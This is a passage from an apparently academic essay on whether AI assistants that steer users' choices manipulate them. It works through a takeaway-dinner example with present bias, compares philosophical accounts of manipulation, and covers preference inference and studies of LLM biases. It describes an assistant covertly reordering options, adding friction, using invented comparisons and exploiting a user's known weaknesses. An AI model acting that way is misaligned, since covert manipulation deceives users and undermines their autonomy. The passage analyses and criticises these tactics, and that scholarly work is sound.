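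|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Hidden exploitation of a weakness | No | No | Plausibly | Yes |
| Noggle | Introducing a mistake | No | No, unless it exaggerates | Only if the position misleads | Yes |
| Sunstein | Too little appeal to reflective choice | No | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Tarsney | Moving the choice away from what the user would endorse | No | No | No | No, but it is deceptive |

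All four accounts support telling the user about the pattern and give grounds for condemning the lie. They disagree mainly about the silent list, which is also what a company is most likely to build. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) argues that this kind of influence is hard to spot because it sits in default settings, suggestions and ordinary conversation, where it can pass for help.

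The verdicts change if the user is the nurse for whom takeaway is the better dinner. On Tarsney's account, even a truthful reminder would then be manipulative if it tended to make her cook. That seems too harsh, since the reminder gave her accurate information and left her to decide. Tarsney wants AI systems to meet stricter standards than people, partly because they can influence so many people at once, but it would be more natural to call this reminder bad advice than manipulation.

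The result of Tarsney's test also depends on when the user thinks the choice over. He doesn't assume that people under semi-ideal conditions reason well, so that researchers could test his standard without first settling what counts as rational. But the takeaway user already has most of the relevant information at ten o'clock. If half an hour of thought left their present bias in place, they might endorse the curry, and the reminder would count as manipulative. The same reminder wouldn't count as manipulative if they had thought it over at noon.

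Tarsney's account does have a big advantage when nobody intended the influence, because it depends only on effects on the user. A system trained on what users accept could learn to put the omelette first without anyone at the company planning it. Wilkinson requires intention, as do Susser and colleagues, so they would have to find it in the company's decision to train the system that way or to keep using it.

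Klenk (2021) offers an alternative in *(Online) manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is sometimes open but always careless. In his version of the "negligent influence" account, manipulators don't choose their method for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. This fits a system that repeats whichever messages lead to the most home-cooked dinners. On this view, even a true reminder could be manipulative if the system would just as readily have sent a false one that worked better.

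### Levy's reply that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) that nudges usually don't bypass reasoning, contrary to what much of this debate assumes, because they give people reasons. For example, if employees read a pension default as advice from the company, it is rational for them to follow it, even if they don't notice that they're doing so.

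Levy discusses a study in which lung specialists considered a patient's symptoms. When no CT scan had been ordered, 54% ordered one. When another doctor had already ordered one, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that the other doctor's decision was evidence too, and that it made sense for the specialists to take it into account.

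Levy gives a similar explanation of why candidates at the top of a ballot get extra votes. Voters may treat the order as a recommendation, which is usually a reasonable way to read a list. This misleads them because ballots often list candidates alphabetically or by lot. The effect is strongest among voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people give the order less weight when they have better information. On his view, the voters are still reasoning, but from bad evidence.

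This means listing the omelette first could be honest advice for the takeaway user. If the assistant does this because the user said that morning that they wanted to cook, the order gives them a reason to choose the omelette. If a restaurant paid for the top spot, the order gives them a bad reason. Levy thinks bad defaults undermine autonomy in the same way as bad arguments, so his defence doesn't cover everything a company might do with a list.

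It also assumes that the user reads the list correctly. Someone who asks "What's open near me?" probably expects the nearest or best-rated restaurant at the top, and would misunderstand why the omelette is there. The assistant could fix this by adding "You said this morning you wanted to cook", but that would turn an unexplained list into a reminder. Levy's argument also works less well when the assistant adds extra taps before the restaurant list. The user may take them as a sign that the assistant disapproves, but they work mainly by annoying the user, not by giving evidence about what to have for dinner.

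Hausman and Welch accept that persuasion is rarely pure, since a person may win an argument because of a nice smile or an air of authority. But they still see a large difference between trying to persuade someone with facts and trying to take advantage of their inattention. Levy is probably right that "bypass" describes many nudges badly. Even so, a company can give people reasons while caring only about whether they comply, and that attitude is no more respectful if Levy is right.

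### Removing a bias and using one

Another reply is that present bias is already distorting the user's judgment at ten o'clock, so an assistant that offsets the bias might restore that judgment instead of bypassing it. Hausman and Welch partly agree. They think a nudge is less of a threat when people would have chosen just as badly without it. They also approve of measures that "merely counteract foibles" without pushing people towards either option, such as cooling-off periods and rules that make people choose actively. But they think that deliberately shaping someone's choice still imposes one person's will on another.

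Whether this reply works depends on how the assistant offsets the bias. In the earlier example, with a beta of 0.6, takeaway was worth −1.2 to the user in the morning and +1.2 at ten. The assistant could ask the user at nine what they want to eat at ten. The pleasure is then still in the future, as it was in the morning, so the user chooses to cook. The assistant has asked when the bias doesn't favour takeaway, without adding anything to either side, and the user could still change their mind at ten.

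The other approach is to add a nuisance at ten, such as extra taps that lower takeaway's value to the user by 1.3 units, to −0.1. The taps work only because of present bias. If the user felt the same nuisance the next day, they would count it as 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.78 and still order. Hausman (2022) makes the general point in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that such nudges correct flaws in people's thinking through the same mechanisms that create them.

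The two approaches lead to the same dinner here, but they lead to different ones when the options change. Suppose the user is considering a cheap bowl of soup from the place downstairs, or a huge, expensive banquet.

| Takeaway | Pleasure at ten | Displeasure later | Better choice | If asked at nine | At ten, with the extra taps |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2.4 | 2 | Order | Orders (+0.24) | Cooks (−0.1) |
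| Curry | 6 | 8 | Cook | Cooks (−1.2) | Cooks (−0.1) |
| Banquet | 8 | 10 | Cook | Cooks (−1.2) | Orders (+0.7) |

The taps work for the curry, but they also discourage the soup and fail to stop the banquet. The user who chooses at nine can respond to what is on offer, and so gets all three right. The invented comparison has the same weakness, because pressure to copy the neighbours has nothing to do with whether tonight's takeaway is a good idea.

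A more sophisticated assistant could adjust the nuisance to each meal. Because the user ignores 40% of the later displeasure, it would need to add 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 units of nuisance for the curry and only 0.8 for the soup. The user would then choose correctly every time, as if they had no bias. But the assistant would have to know how much the user will dislike the consequences of each meal, and it would be doing the weighing for them, so the judgment behind their choices would increasingly be the assistant's. The claim that offsetting a bias restores judgment therefore holds for asking earlier, but not for adding pressure against the bias.

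Asking earlier isn't entirely neutral either, because the company has picked an hour when it expects the user to choose cooking. At ten, the user might say that only a hungry person knows what dinner is worth. But asking earlier still leaves the user to compare the meals, and they can choose takeaway at nine.

### When the assistant knows this user's weakness

A cafeteria director who puts fruit first relies on a tendency that most people share, whereas an assistant can rely on a weakness it has found in one person. Susser and colleagues see this as one reason information technology is so well suited to manipulation. They cite a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenage users felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. They also imagine a psychiatrist who advertises treatment to people suspected of having depression, and only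 at the times of day when they feel worst. They would call that manipulative, even though the advertisements could be accurate and the treatment could help.

To see what the personal knowledge adds, suppose the neighbours really do spend half as much on takeaways, and the assistant tells the user this because its records show that the user gives in to comparisons. Susser and colleagues would probably still object, because the assistant has secretly targeted a weakness. Noggle's account also gives some reason to object, since the neighbours' spending has little bearing on whether this user should cook, and the assistant is counting on the user to give it too much weight. For Tarsney, knowing the weakness matters only if it changes what the user ends up believing or doing.

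In Wilkinson's water bill example, the company prints the comparison for everyone and doesn't know who will simply conform and who will look for a leak, so it can honestly say that it is giving customers information to use as they like. An assistant can't honestly say this if it knows how the user will react and chose the comparison for that reason. Even if the assistant presented the same fact as the bill, its developers could much less plausibly claim that they were only informing people.

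None of this establishes how much control the user loses. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues that researchers need to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy rather than infer it from a definition. For example, a user who ignores the message about the neighbours has lost very little control, however cynically the company chose it.

An assistant can also use what it knows about a user to help them reason. The same records might show that the user ignores percentages but thinks carefully about weekly totals, so the assistant could say "$100 a week" instead of "12% of your income". In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy defends a similar approach, "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a source that people won't reflexively reject. Critics object that this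 still takes advantage of how people's minds happen to work. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy answers that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways, but that this is no cause for special concern.

Bovens's example of the car buyers suggests that we can tell the cases apart by asking what would happen if the user found out why the assistant chose its words. If the user learned that it gives weekly totals because they find those easier to follow, they would still have the $100 to consider. But they would probably stop listening to the assistant if they learned that it mentions the neighbours because they always give in to comparisons.

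## The problem of telling a bias from a preference

People who want assistants to correct biases and critics who object that this bypasses judgment both assume that the assistant is right about the user. Other critics doubt that it can be. When someone orders takeaway at ten at night, an outsider often can't tell whether they have made a mistake or just wanted takeaway. If an assistant often can't tell either, its steering will sometimes push people away from what is good for them, even when the motive is kind and the method is open.

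### What a paternalist needs to know

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, take their argument from Hayek's case against socialist planning. Hayek held that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered pieces, spread across all the people in it, so anyone who imagines a planner with all of it has assumed the problem away. Rizzo and Whitman think behavioural economists do the same with people's preferences. They accept for the sake of argument that the biases are real. Even so, a paternalist would have to know:

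- what people truly prefer
- how strong each bias is
- what people already do to control it
- how their biases interact
- whether outside help would make them give up their own efforts
- how much people differ in all these respects

An assistant that knows one user well has an advantage on the last point, but the others remain hard even with a single user. Suppose the user counts tomorrow's costs at only 70% but also overestimates them by 40%. The two errors nearly cancel, since 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98, so the user decides almost as they would with neither error. An assistant that corrected only the impatience would make them too strict with themselves.

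Small differences in the strength of a bias can also greatly change the best policy. Rizzo and Whitman cite O'Donoghue and Rabin's model of the best tax on an unhealthy product when half the population has no self-control problem (a beta of 1). If the other half has a beta of 0.99, the best tax is about 5%. If their beta is 0.90, it is about 64%. Published estimates of how heavily people discount the future vary widely, so a government could easily set such a tax far too high or too low.

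Rizzo and Whitman also cite a study by Joel Waldfogel, who compared how people valued their own purchases with how they valued gifts. Per dollar spent, they valued their own purchases 10 to 18% more. Only partners, and possibly grandparents, chose gifts about as well as the recipients chose for themselves. Rizzo and Whitman infer that policymakers, who know less about people than their friends do, are unlikely to do better. The argument is weaker against an assistant, which may know more about a user's purchases than most friends do. The study also provides little evidence about temptation, because it covered things like sweaters, books and CDs rather than choices between pleasure now and harm later.

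In *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, Rizzo and Whitman respond to a later article by Sunstein. They read him as believing that behavioural policy can overcome the knowledge problem, or plausibly could. A choice engine with a long record of one user's decisions would test that belief under favourable conditions.

### Three explanations for the same order

An order history reveals little, as a new example with invented numbers shows. As before, we ignore delta, so beta is the only discount factor. The user orders takeaway at ten, and there are three possible explanations.

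| Explanation | Pleasure at ten | Later cost | Beta | Value at ten | Value a day ahead | Better choice |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 10 | 12 | 0.7 | +1.6, orders | −1.4, declines | Cook |
| Fondness for takeaway | 10 | 8 | 1 | +2, orders | +2, orders | Order |
| A hard day | 14, but the user expected 10 | 12 | 1 | +2, orders | −2, declines | Order |

A user with present bias counts the later cost as 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so takeaway seems worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6. They order it, although they would be 2 units better off cooking. A user who simply likes takeaway gets 10 − 8 = 2 units from it and is right to order, but their order history looks the same as the biased user's.

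These two users would choose differently if they had to decide a day ahead. All the consequences are then in the future, so the user with present bias values takeaway at 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4 and declines it, while the user who is fond of takeaway still wants it. Someone who resolves every morning to cook but then orders takeaway therefore seems to have present bias, and economists usually rely on this kind of reversal as evidence.

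But a hard day could produce the same reversal. The day before, this user expects 10 units of pleasure and declines, because the cost is 12. Then work goes badly, and a hot meal cooked by somebody else is worth 14, so the user orders and is right to do so. Rizzo and Whitman quote Daniel Read, who makes the same point about a dieter who promises to skip the tiramisu and then eats it. The dieter may be weak-willed, or may only now have realised how good it looks.

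So the present-bias and hard-day explanations predict the same two choices but call for opposite advice. If the assistant assumes present bias, it might add 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 units of nuisance at ten to make up for the part of the downside that the user ignores. The user with present bias would then cook and be better off. The user who had a hard day would also cook, because 2 − 3.6 = −1.6, and would miss out on 2 units.

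The assistant could gather more evidence by asking at nine. A user who wants takeaway because the day was hard already knows at nine that it was hard and chooses takeaway, whereas a user with present bias still declines. But if the extra pleasure comes from a hunger that the user doesn't feel until ten, they would also decline at nine, and both explanations would again predict the same answer. Each new question can rule out a particular rival explanation, but only if someone has thought of that explanation first.

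The user planned to cook twelve times but did so only twice, which also counts against the simplest version of the hard-day explanation. If ten evenings out of twelve are hard, a user with accurate expectations would have stopped expecting 10 units of pleasure. So the user is making a mistake, but it may be in the morning forecast rather than the order at ten. In that case, it would be useful for the assistant to say "You'll probably be exhausted tonight" and perhaps suggest a cheaper takeaway.

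### The rational agent inside

Even with every fact about the user's evenings, somebody would have to decide which choices express what the user really wants. Rizzo and Whitman describe a person who treats $100 in two years as equal to $90 in one year, but $100 in one year as equal to only $80 now. Two simple changes would each make this person consistent. They could treat $100 in one year as equal to $90 now, or $100 in two years as equal to $80 in one year. Economists who want to correct present bias generally choose the first, more patient version, and Rizzo and Whitman see no good reason for this.

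People may know more when they act than when they plan, as the user does after a hard day. So the common argument that people plan calmly and act in the heat of the moment doesn't settle which choice reflects their real preference. Regret doesn't settle it either, because the guilt the user might feel the next morning is also a passing emotional state. Rizzo and Whitman cite studies by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, who found that over time, people regret their indulgences less and their missed pleasures more.

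In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question the way many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, hunger, tiredness and the order of the dishes affect the shell, while the agent inside always knows what it wants. They object that nobody who uses this picture explains the inner agent's psychology.

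Their examples show how hard it is to find such an agent. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends the reconstruction of preferences against this criticism by arguing that economists need only structural rationality, which is about whether people's preferences fit together, and not procedural rationality, which is about how people reason. That would remove the odd psychology. But the patient and impatient versions of a person both have preferences that fit together, so an assistant can't use consistency alone to decide which one to serve.

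Infante and colleagues' argument doesn't rule out mistakes about dinner. The user who orders takeaway has something like a considered view, since they make the same resolution every morning. But the claim that a present-biased user would be better off cooking relies on a kind of inner agent, a version of the user with no present bias (a beta of 1).

### Why more data doesn't settle it

Even a complete record of a user's behaviour is unlikely to show whether a choice reflects a bias or a preference. The reason is a result that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer what someone wants from what they do.

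They divide any explanation of a person into two parts. The reward function, R, describes the person's goals by scoring every action in every situation. The planner, p, turns those goals into behaviour, and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's "policy", π, is what they would do in every situation, and an explanation fits if p(R) = π. They generously assume that the observer knows π perfectly.

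Even so, any goals fit any behaviour. Whatever R is, there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. The natural response is to prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as an explanation can be. For the takeaway user they would be:

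| Explanation | What the user wants | How the user acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | Does the same things whatever they want |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what they do, including resolving to cook and then ordering | Always picks the best action |
| Perfectly perverse | To avoid exactly what they do | Always picks the worst action |

The proof is that any explanation that fits can be turned into a description of the behaviour with very little extra code, by applying p to R. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd explanation is that shortest description plus a few lines, such as "give a score of 1 to whatever the user does". A sensible explanation can therefore be at most a few lines shorter than an absurd one.

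Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. We can reverse the goals in the present-bias explanation, so that the user dislikes hot dinners and enjoys sleeping badly, and then reverse the planner, so that it treats every goal as its opposite. The reversals cancel, because (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the new explanation predicts the same behavior with a program that is hardly any longer.

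Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because they have to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Caution would not protect the assistant either, because whatever it did, some set of goals that fits the behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Nobody would build an assistant that took the perverse explanation seriously, and people dismiss it at once when they think about each other. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this only because they share "normative assumptions" about what humans want and what counts as a mistake. They show that an observer can't get these assumptions from behaviour alone, but suggest that a few of them might be enough to infer the rest from data.

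We can rule out the perverse user by common sense, but we can't decide between present bias and a hard day that way, because both are ordinary. A developer who wants the assistant to decide has to add another assumption, and users may never learn what it was.

### Inferring preferences by assuming a bias

Two years earlier, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had shown how a program can use an assumption of this kind to infer a person's tastes and biases from their actions. The program assumes that the person may discount an outcome *d* steps away to 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience. Beta is a simplified version of the same idea. The program also allows for random errors and false beliefs, and looks for the combinations of tastes and biases that make the person's actions likely.

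They tested it on imaginary people walking around a small map with doughnut shops and a vegetarian café. One person sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation.

In one test, a person goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes the long route to the café once. A program that assumed only random errors would infer that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes little sense otherwise. When the researchers showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points.

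This shows that preferences can differ from the most frequent choice, and that a program can reason about the difference. It doesn't show that the program finds people's real preferences. The walkers were imaginary, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's answers with other people's guesses, which were close to evenly split. They say that finding a better standard is a priority for future work.

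Their program is also limited to the explanations they gave it. In another experiment, where people didn't know how much the walker knew, explanations such as "he did not know there was a closer location" scored higher than temptation. The program allows for that kind of ignorance, but not for a person who enjoys the same meal more on some days than on others, so it could not infer the hard-day explanation from the takeaway user's choices.

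An assistant that steers its user's choices can also spoil its evidence of what the user prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people like the products. Similarly, if an assistant has put omelettes first for a month, its record of the user's choices will make the user seem to like omelettes.

### Predicting a choice and detecting a bias

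In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested how well language models predict choices that biases affect. A chatbot gave each of 1,648 participants one of six choice problems. Three tested framing effects, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with an existing option. Before presenting the problem, the chatbot either asked easy yes-or-no questions or had participants compare and remember details such as musicians' fees and ratings.

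The participants showed clear status quo bias in two of the three problems designed to test it. Two framing effects appeared clearly only after the demanding chat. The other framing problem and the investment problem produced no clear bias.

Pilli and Nallur then asked models to predict each person's choice between two options. The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Choice problem | From the problem alone | With demographics | With demographics and the earlier chat |
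|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky choice (framing) | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Restaurant distance (framing) | 47% | 48% | 48% |
| Public transport or car (framing) | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Budget allocation (status quo) | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Investment (status quo) | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| College job (status quo) | 61% | 56% | 53% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so the model did well on some problems and no better than chance on others. The earlier chat improved accuracy, but Pilli and Nallur found that little of the gain came from personalisation. When they replaced the participants' messages with random text, accuracy barely changed. The models seem to have used the structure of the conversation rather than what each participant had said.

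Models did better at reproducing group patterns. Pilli and Nallur made twelve comparisons, one for each problem after each type of chat. With neutral instructions, GPT-4.1 correctly predicted whether the group would show a bias in nine of them (75%). In the other three, it predicted a bias that people hadn't shown. GPT-5 did worse, at 33% to 67% depending on its instructions. The models also often exaggerated the size of an effect. In the college job problem, the effect of the status quo, on a scale from 0 to about 3.14, was 0.46 for people after the easy chat and 2.78 for GPT-4.1.

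These models are no longer the best available, and a short chat about an unrelated topic provides little information about a person. An assistant with months of conversations might do much better. Pilli and Nallur cite work by Park and colleagues in which models given long interviews predicted individuals' answers well. But GPT-5's poor results suggest that newer models aren't automatically better at predicting people.

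Better predictions wouldn't solve the main problem, which is telling a bias from a preference. In the earlier example, targeting had to detect who has a bias with 62.5% accuracy to match a uniform nudge. GPT-4.1 exceeded that figure on three of the six problems, but it was predicting what people choose. Each participant saw only one version of a problem, so the study can show that a group is biased but not which of its members are. Someone who stays at their current college may have preferred it all along. Similarly, an assistant could predict all of the takeaway user's orders and still not know whether they resulted from present bias or hard days.

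### The assistant's own biases

An assistant that corrects a user's reasoning also needs a sound standard for doing so, but language models have biases of their own. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on 220 types of scenario and collected 2.8 million answers. Depending on the model and the situation, 17.8% to 57.3% of answers fitted a known bias. Larger models tended to do better, and more detailed prompts usually helped.

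The exception was overattribution, which means explaining what people do by their character instead of their circumstances. One example is an interviewer who decides that an irritable candidate is a poor fit, without asking if something is wrong. More detail made this bias worse, by up to 8.8%. An assistant with the same tendency would tend to blame the takeaway user's choices on weak will rather than a hard day, and a longer record of the user's evenings might not help.

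The test shows how easily researchers can mistake a preference for a bias. Knipper and colleagues describe a choice between a guaranteed 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so they count taking the 100 coins as biased. But a cautious person might reasonably prefer the guaranteed gain.

A conversation can also change a model's biases. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) gave eight older models decision problems with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed a human bias. They scored the strength of each model's own bias from 0 to 1. Without an earlier message, the average scores were between 0.34 and 0.44. A biased message raised the score in six of the eight models, by 0.02 to 0.05.

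Most of the models became more biased after any earlier message, even a neutral one. In seven of the eight, a neutral message raised the score, usually by a little more than a biased one did. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a neutral message added 0.086 and a biased one added 0.051. The models also didn't pick up the particular bias that the user had expressed, which further suggests that the increase didn't come from the user's bias.

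The increases are small, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku became less biased after either kind of message. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things will take, was the only bias that a biased message consistently strengthened across all eight models. An assistant with this bias might be too optimistic about the takeaway user's morning plan to cook, and then treat the evening order as the mistake.

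### Asking, choosing in advance and correcting clear errors

The assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking the user whether they've had a long day and whether takeaway usually ruins their sleep. The first answer would help a lot in telling whether present bias or a hard day explains the choice.

Rizzo and Whitman doubt that such answers reveal much. Someone can say "I want to save more" without giving anything up, so they may be expressing a wish they wouldn't make sacrifices for. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions. They already assume that the observer knows what a person would do in every situation, including how the person would answer questions. So their result still applies to an assistant that asks, unless the assistant also assumes that people's answers usually reflect what they want.

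That assumption seems reasonable for dinner. A user's answers are imperfect evidence, but so is an order history, and the user knows things that no record contains. But asking can't settle which answer should count when the user says "make me cook" in the morning and "leave me alone" at ten at night. Sunstein's standard, "as judged by themselves", doesn't settle this either.

Choices made in advance are better evidence than talk if they take some effort or sacrifice. Rizzo and Whitman accept them as evidence, though they are sceptical about nearly everything else. They describe a worker who tends to drink away his pay and starts taking a different route home or asks his employer to pay his wages into a bank. Either step shows that he has a self-control problem and what he wants to do about it.

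The assistant could offer to lock the takeaway user's delivery app until the next day. A user who has present bias and knows it would accept up to 1.4 units of trouble for the lock, because tonight's takeaway, viewed from the day before, looks like a net loss of 1.4 units. Suppose instead that the user has no present bias, but half their evenings are hard, and takeaway brings 14 units of pleasure on those evenings and 6 on the others. They would refuse the lock, because they would lose 2 units on each hard evening. The user's response to the offer therefore distinguishes present bias from a preference that varies between evenings, which the morning resolution could not do.

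This test works less well for users who don't understand themselves. A naive user with present bias expects to cook tonight and sees no need for a lock, so refusing one doesn't show that a user is unbiased. A user who keeps forgetting how hard the evenings are might accept a lock and suffer for it. Advance choices can also depend on passing moods. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than after lunch.

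Honouring the lock at ten also means putting what the user wants in the morning ahead of what they want in the evening. That is a value judgment, but it is fairly easy to defend when the user asked for the lock and can still get a meal some other way.

The most cautious policy is to correct only clear errors, and Infante and colleagues accept that some exist. In certain energy markets, suppliers sell the same product at different prices, and customers who can't understand complicated tariffs often fail to choose the cheapest. To call this a mistake, we need only assume that people prefer to pay less for the same thing. Likewise, the assistant could point out that the same restaurant charges $4 less if the user orders directly, or that they have already ordered once tonight.

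Few people would object to help like this, and it needs no estimate of beta. But it leaves out most of what Sunstein hopes choice engines will do. No price list ranks an omelette against a curry, so an assistant that corrects only clear errors would find the user a cheaper curry and say nothing about whether to cook.

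## The case for strengthening the user's own judgment instead

Even if an assistant can't tell whether tonight's curry is a mistake, it could help the user get better at judging such choices. Some psychologists and philosophers think an assistant should use its knowledge of a person's biases this way, and leave the choice of dinner to the user.

### What a boost is

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) define boosts as interventions that "target competences rather than immediate behavior". A pension default gets employees to save without teaching them anything about saving. A boost might teach them a rule of thumb, such as splitting their money equally between the available funds, and let them decide whether to use it. Bovens thought nudges typically "work better in the dark", but boosts can't, because they need people's cooperation.

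Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, give an example from medicine. At a certain clinic, 10% of walk-in patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of those with sepsis, 80% have a particular set of symptoms, and so do 10% of those without it. A patient comes in with the symptoms. How likely is sepsis? It is tempting to say 80%, but the formula for such problems, Bayes' theorem, gives a much lower answer:

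(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 47%

Few people can do this in their heads. It gets easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Imagine 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of them have the symptoms. Of the 90 without sepsis, nine also have the symptoms. So 17 patients have the symptoms, and eight of them, or 47%, have sepsis.

An assistant that restates the percentages as counts gives a short-term boost, which helps with one problem. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that short-term boosts largely overlap with Sunstein's "educative" nudges. A long-term boost would teach the user to convert percentages to counts themselves. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a study in which Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught people to do this with a computer tutorial and found no drop in performance after 15 weeks.

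Some boosts can be stated in one sentence. Herzog and Hertwig's *Kompetenzen mit Boosts stärken* recommends that people told that something raises a risk by 100% ask what the risk was before and what it is now. The risk may have risen from 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling boosts from nudges by taking the intervention away. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge. If the assistant has been listing omelettes first without saying so and then stops, the takeaway user will probably go back to curry.

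Checking the user's forecasts of what they'll eat, which have mostly been wrong, would reveal more than checking their dinners, because a user with better judgment might still order takeaway on purpose. The assistant could teach them to look back at the past fortnight before planning tonight's dinner. If they then started to expect takeaway on most evenings, their judgment would have improved even if their dinners hadn't changed.

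This boost also partly avoids the problem of telling a bias from a preference. Once users see the pattern, they can decide for themselves whether they need a lock on the delivery app or a cheaper takeaway, and the assistant doesn't have to know whether the cause is present bias or hard days.

### Mill on choosing as exercise

Brendan McCord's essay for the Cosmos Institute gives a deeper reason to prefer boosts. Sunstein reads Mill as trusting people to choose because they know most about their own lives. McCord replies with another passage of *On Liberty*, where Mill argues that people exercise their judgment only when they make a choice, and that mental and moral powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used". On this reading, choosing matters partly because it improves the judgment of the person who chooses.

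McCord imagines a woman who buys the car that a choice engine recommends. It may well be a better car than she would have picked, but she hasn't weighed the trade-offs or worked out what she wants from a car. This hardly matters if it happens once. If she makes every important decision this way for ten years, she will still have all her options, but she may have lost the ability to tell when to reject the advice.

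McCord would say that she has gained agency, the capacity to get what she wants, and lost autonomy, by which he means setting her own standards for judging her options. He also expects the loss to grow, because the better the engine does compared with her, the more sensible it is for her to defer to it, and the less practice she gets. Her habit of deferring would also benefit a dishonest company, since she would be badly placed to notice if it began selling the top spot in the engine's rankings.

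Most objections to choice engines get weaker as the engines improve, but the objection that they leave people's judgment unexercised gets stronger. It gives Sunstein a reason for freedom that he lacked, one that doesn't depend on who knows more. But it is also a reason for people to make choices themselves, and merely having the right to refuse a recommendation doesn't exercise their judgment.

The comparison with muscles is an empirical claim, however, and could be wrong in several ways. A woman who spends less effort choosing a car might spend more choosing a job. Skill at judging cars may do little to improve her other judgments. And people have long left decisions to doctors, accountants and spouses without any obvious decline in their own judgment. McCord's argument is strongest if people delegate nearly everything to one system and if practice on small decisions helps with large ones.

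### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus shares McCord's worry, but he thinks modern life involves too many decisions for people to manage without help. He proposes an assistant that helps people think by asking questions, as Socrates did. In his view, if a question changes your mind, the new opinion can still be your own, no matter who asked it.

Koralus describes someone in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. They would probably order the same thing if they thought about it for longer. Then the delivery app shows a large banner of the most popular dishes nearby, and they order one of those for fear of missing out. On reflection, they wouldn't care what was popular. He says a judgment is in "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for questioning) if it would survive whatever questions are appropriate to the subject, as the choice of fish would but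 the choice of the popular dish would not.

People don't have to go through these questions every time. Someone who stocks their fridge carefully can eat almost anything in it, because most of it would still seem a good choice after the questions. So an assistant might help the takeaway user more by talking with them on Sunday about what to keep in the freezer than by questioning them at ten at night.

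Koralus's model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students face the main questions but doesn't try to convert them to the tutor's own view. His assistant would learn which questions matter to this user, including those asked in communities the user wants to join, and would try not to tire them out. He also wants:

- privacy strict enough to protect freedom of thought
- security against tampering
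- user control over the settings, so that no company or government can change them without permission
- the ability to learn from users and other assistants, with the users' permission
- a market in which assistants and sets of questions compete
- replaceable parts, so that users can upgrade without giving up control

These features would make it harder for an outsider to take over the assistant, but they don't settle which questions it should ask. "How did you sleep after the last curry?" pushes the takeaway user towards cooking, and "How tired are you?" pushes them towards ordering. Koralus admits that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and he requires the assistant to be genuinely trying to help the user find a judgment that lasts. Users can't easily check whether it is. Their answers may also differ between noon and ten at night, so questioning can reveal the conflict between morning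 and evening without resolving it.

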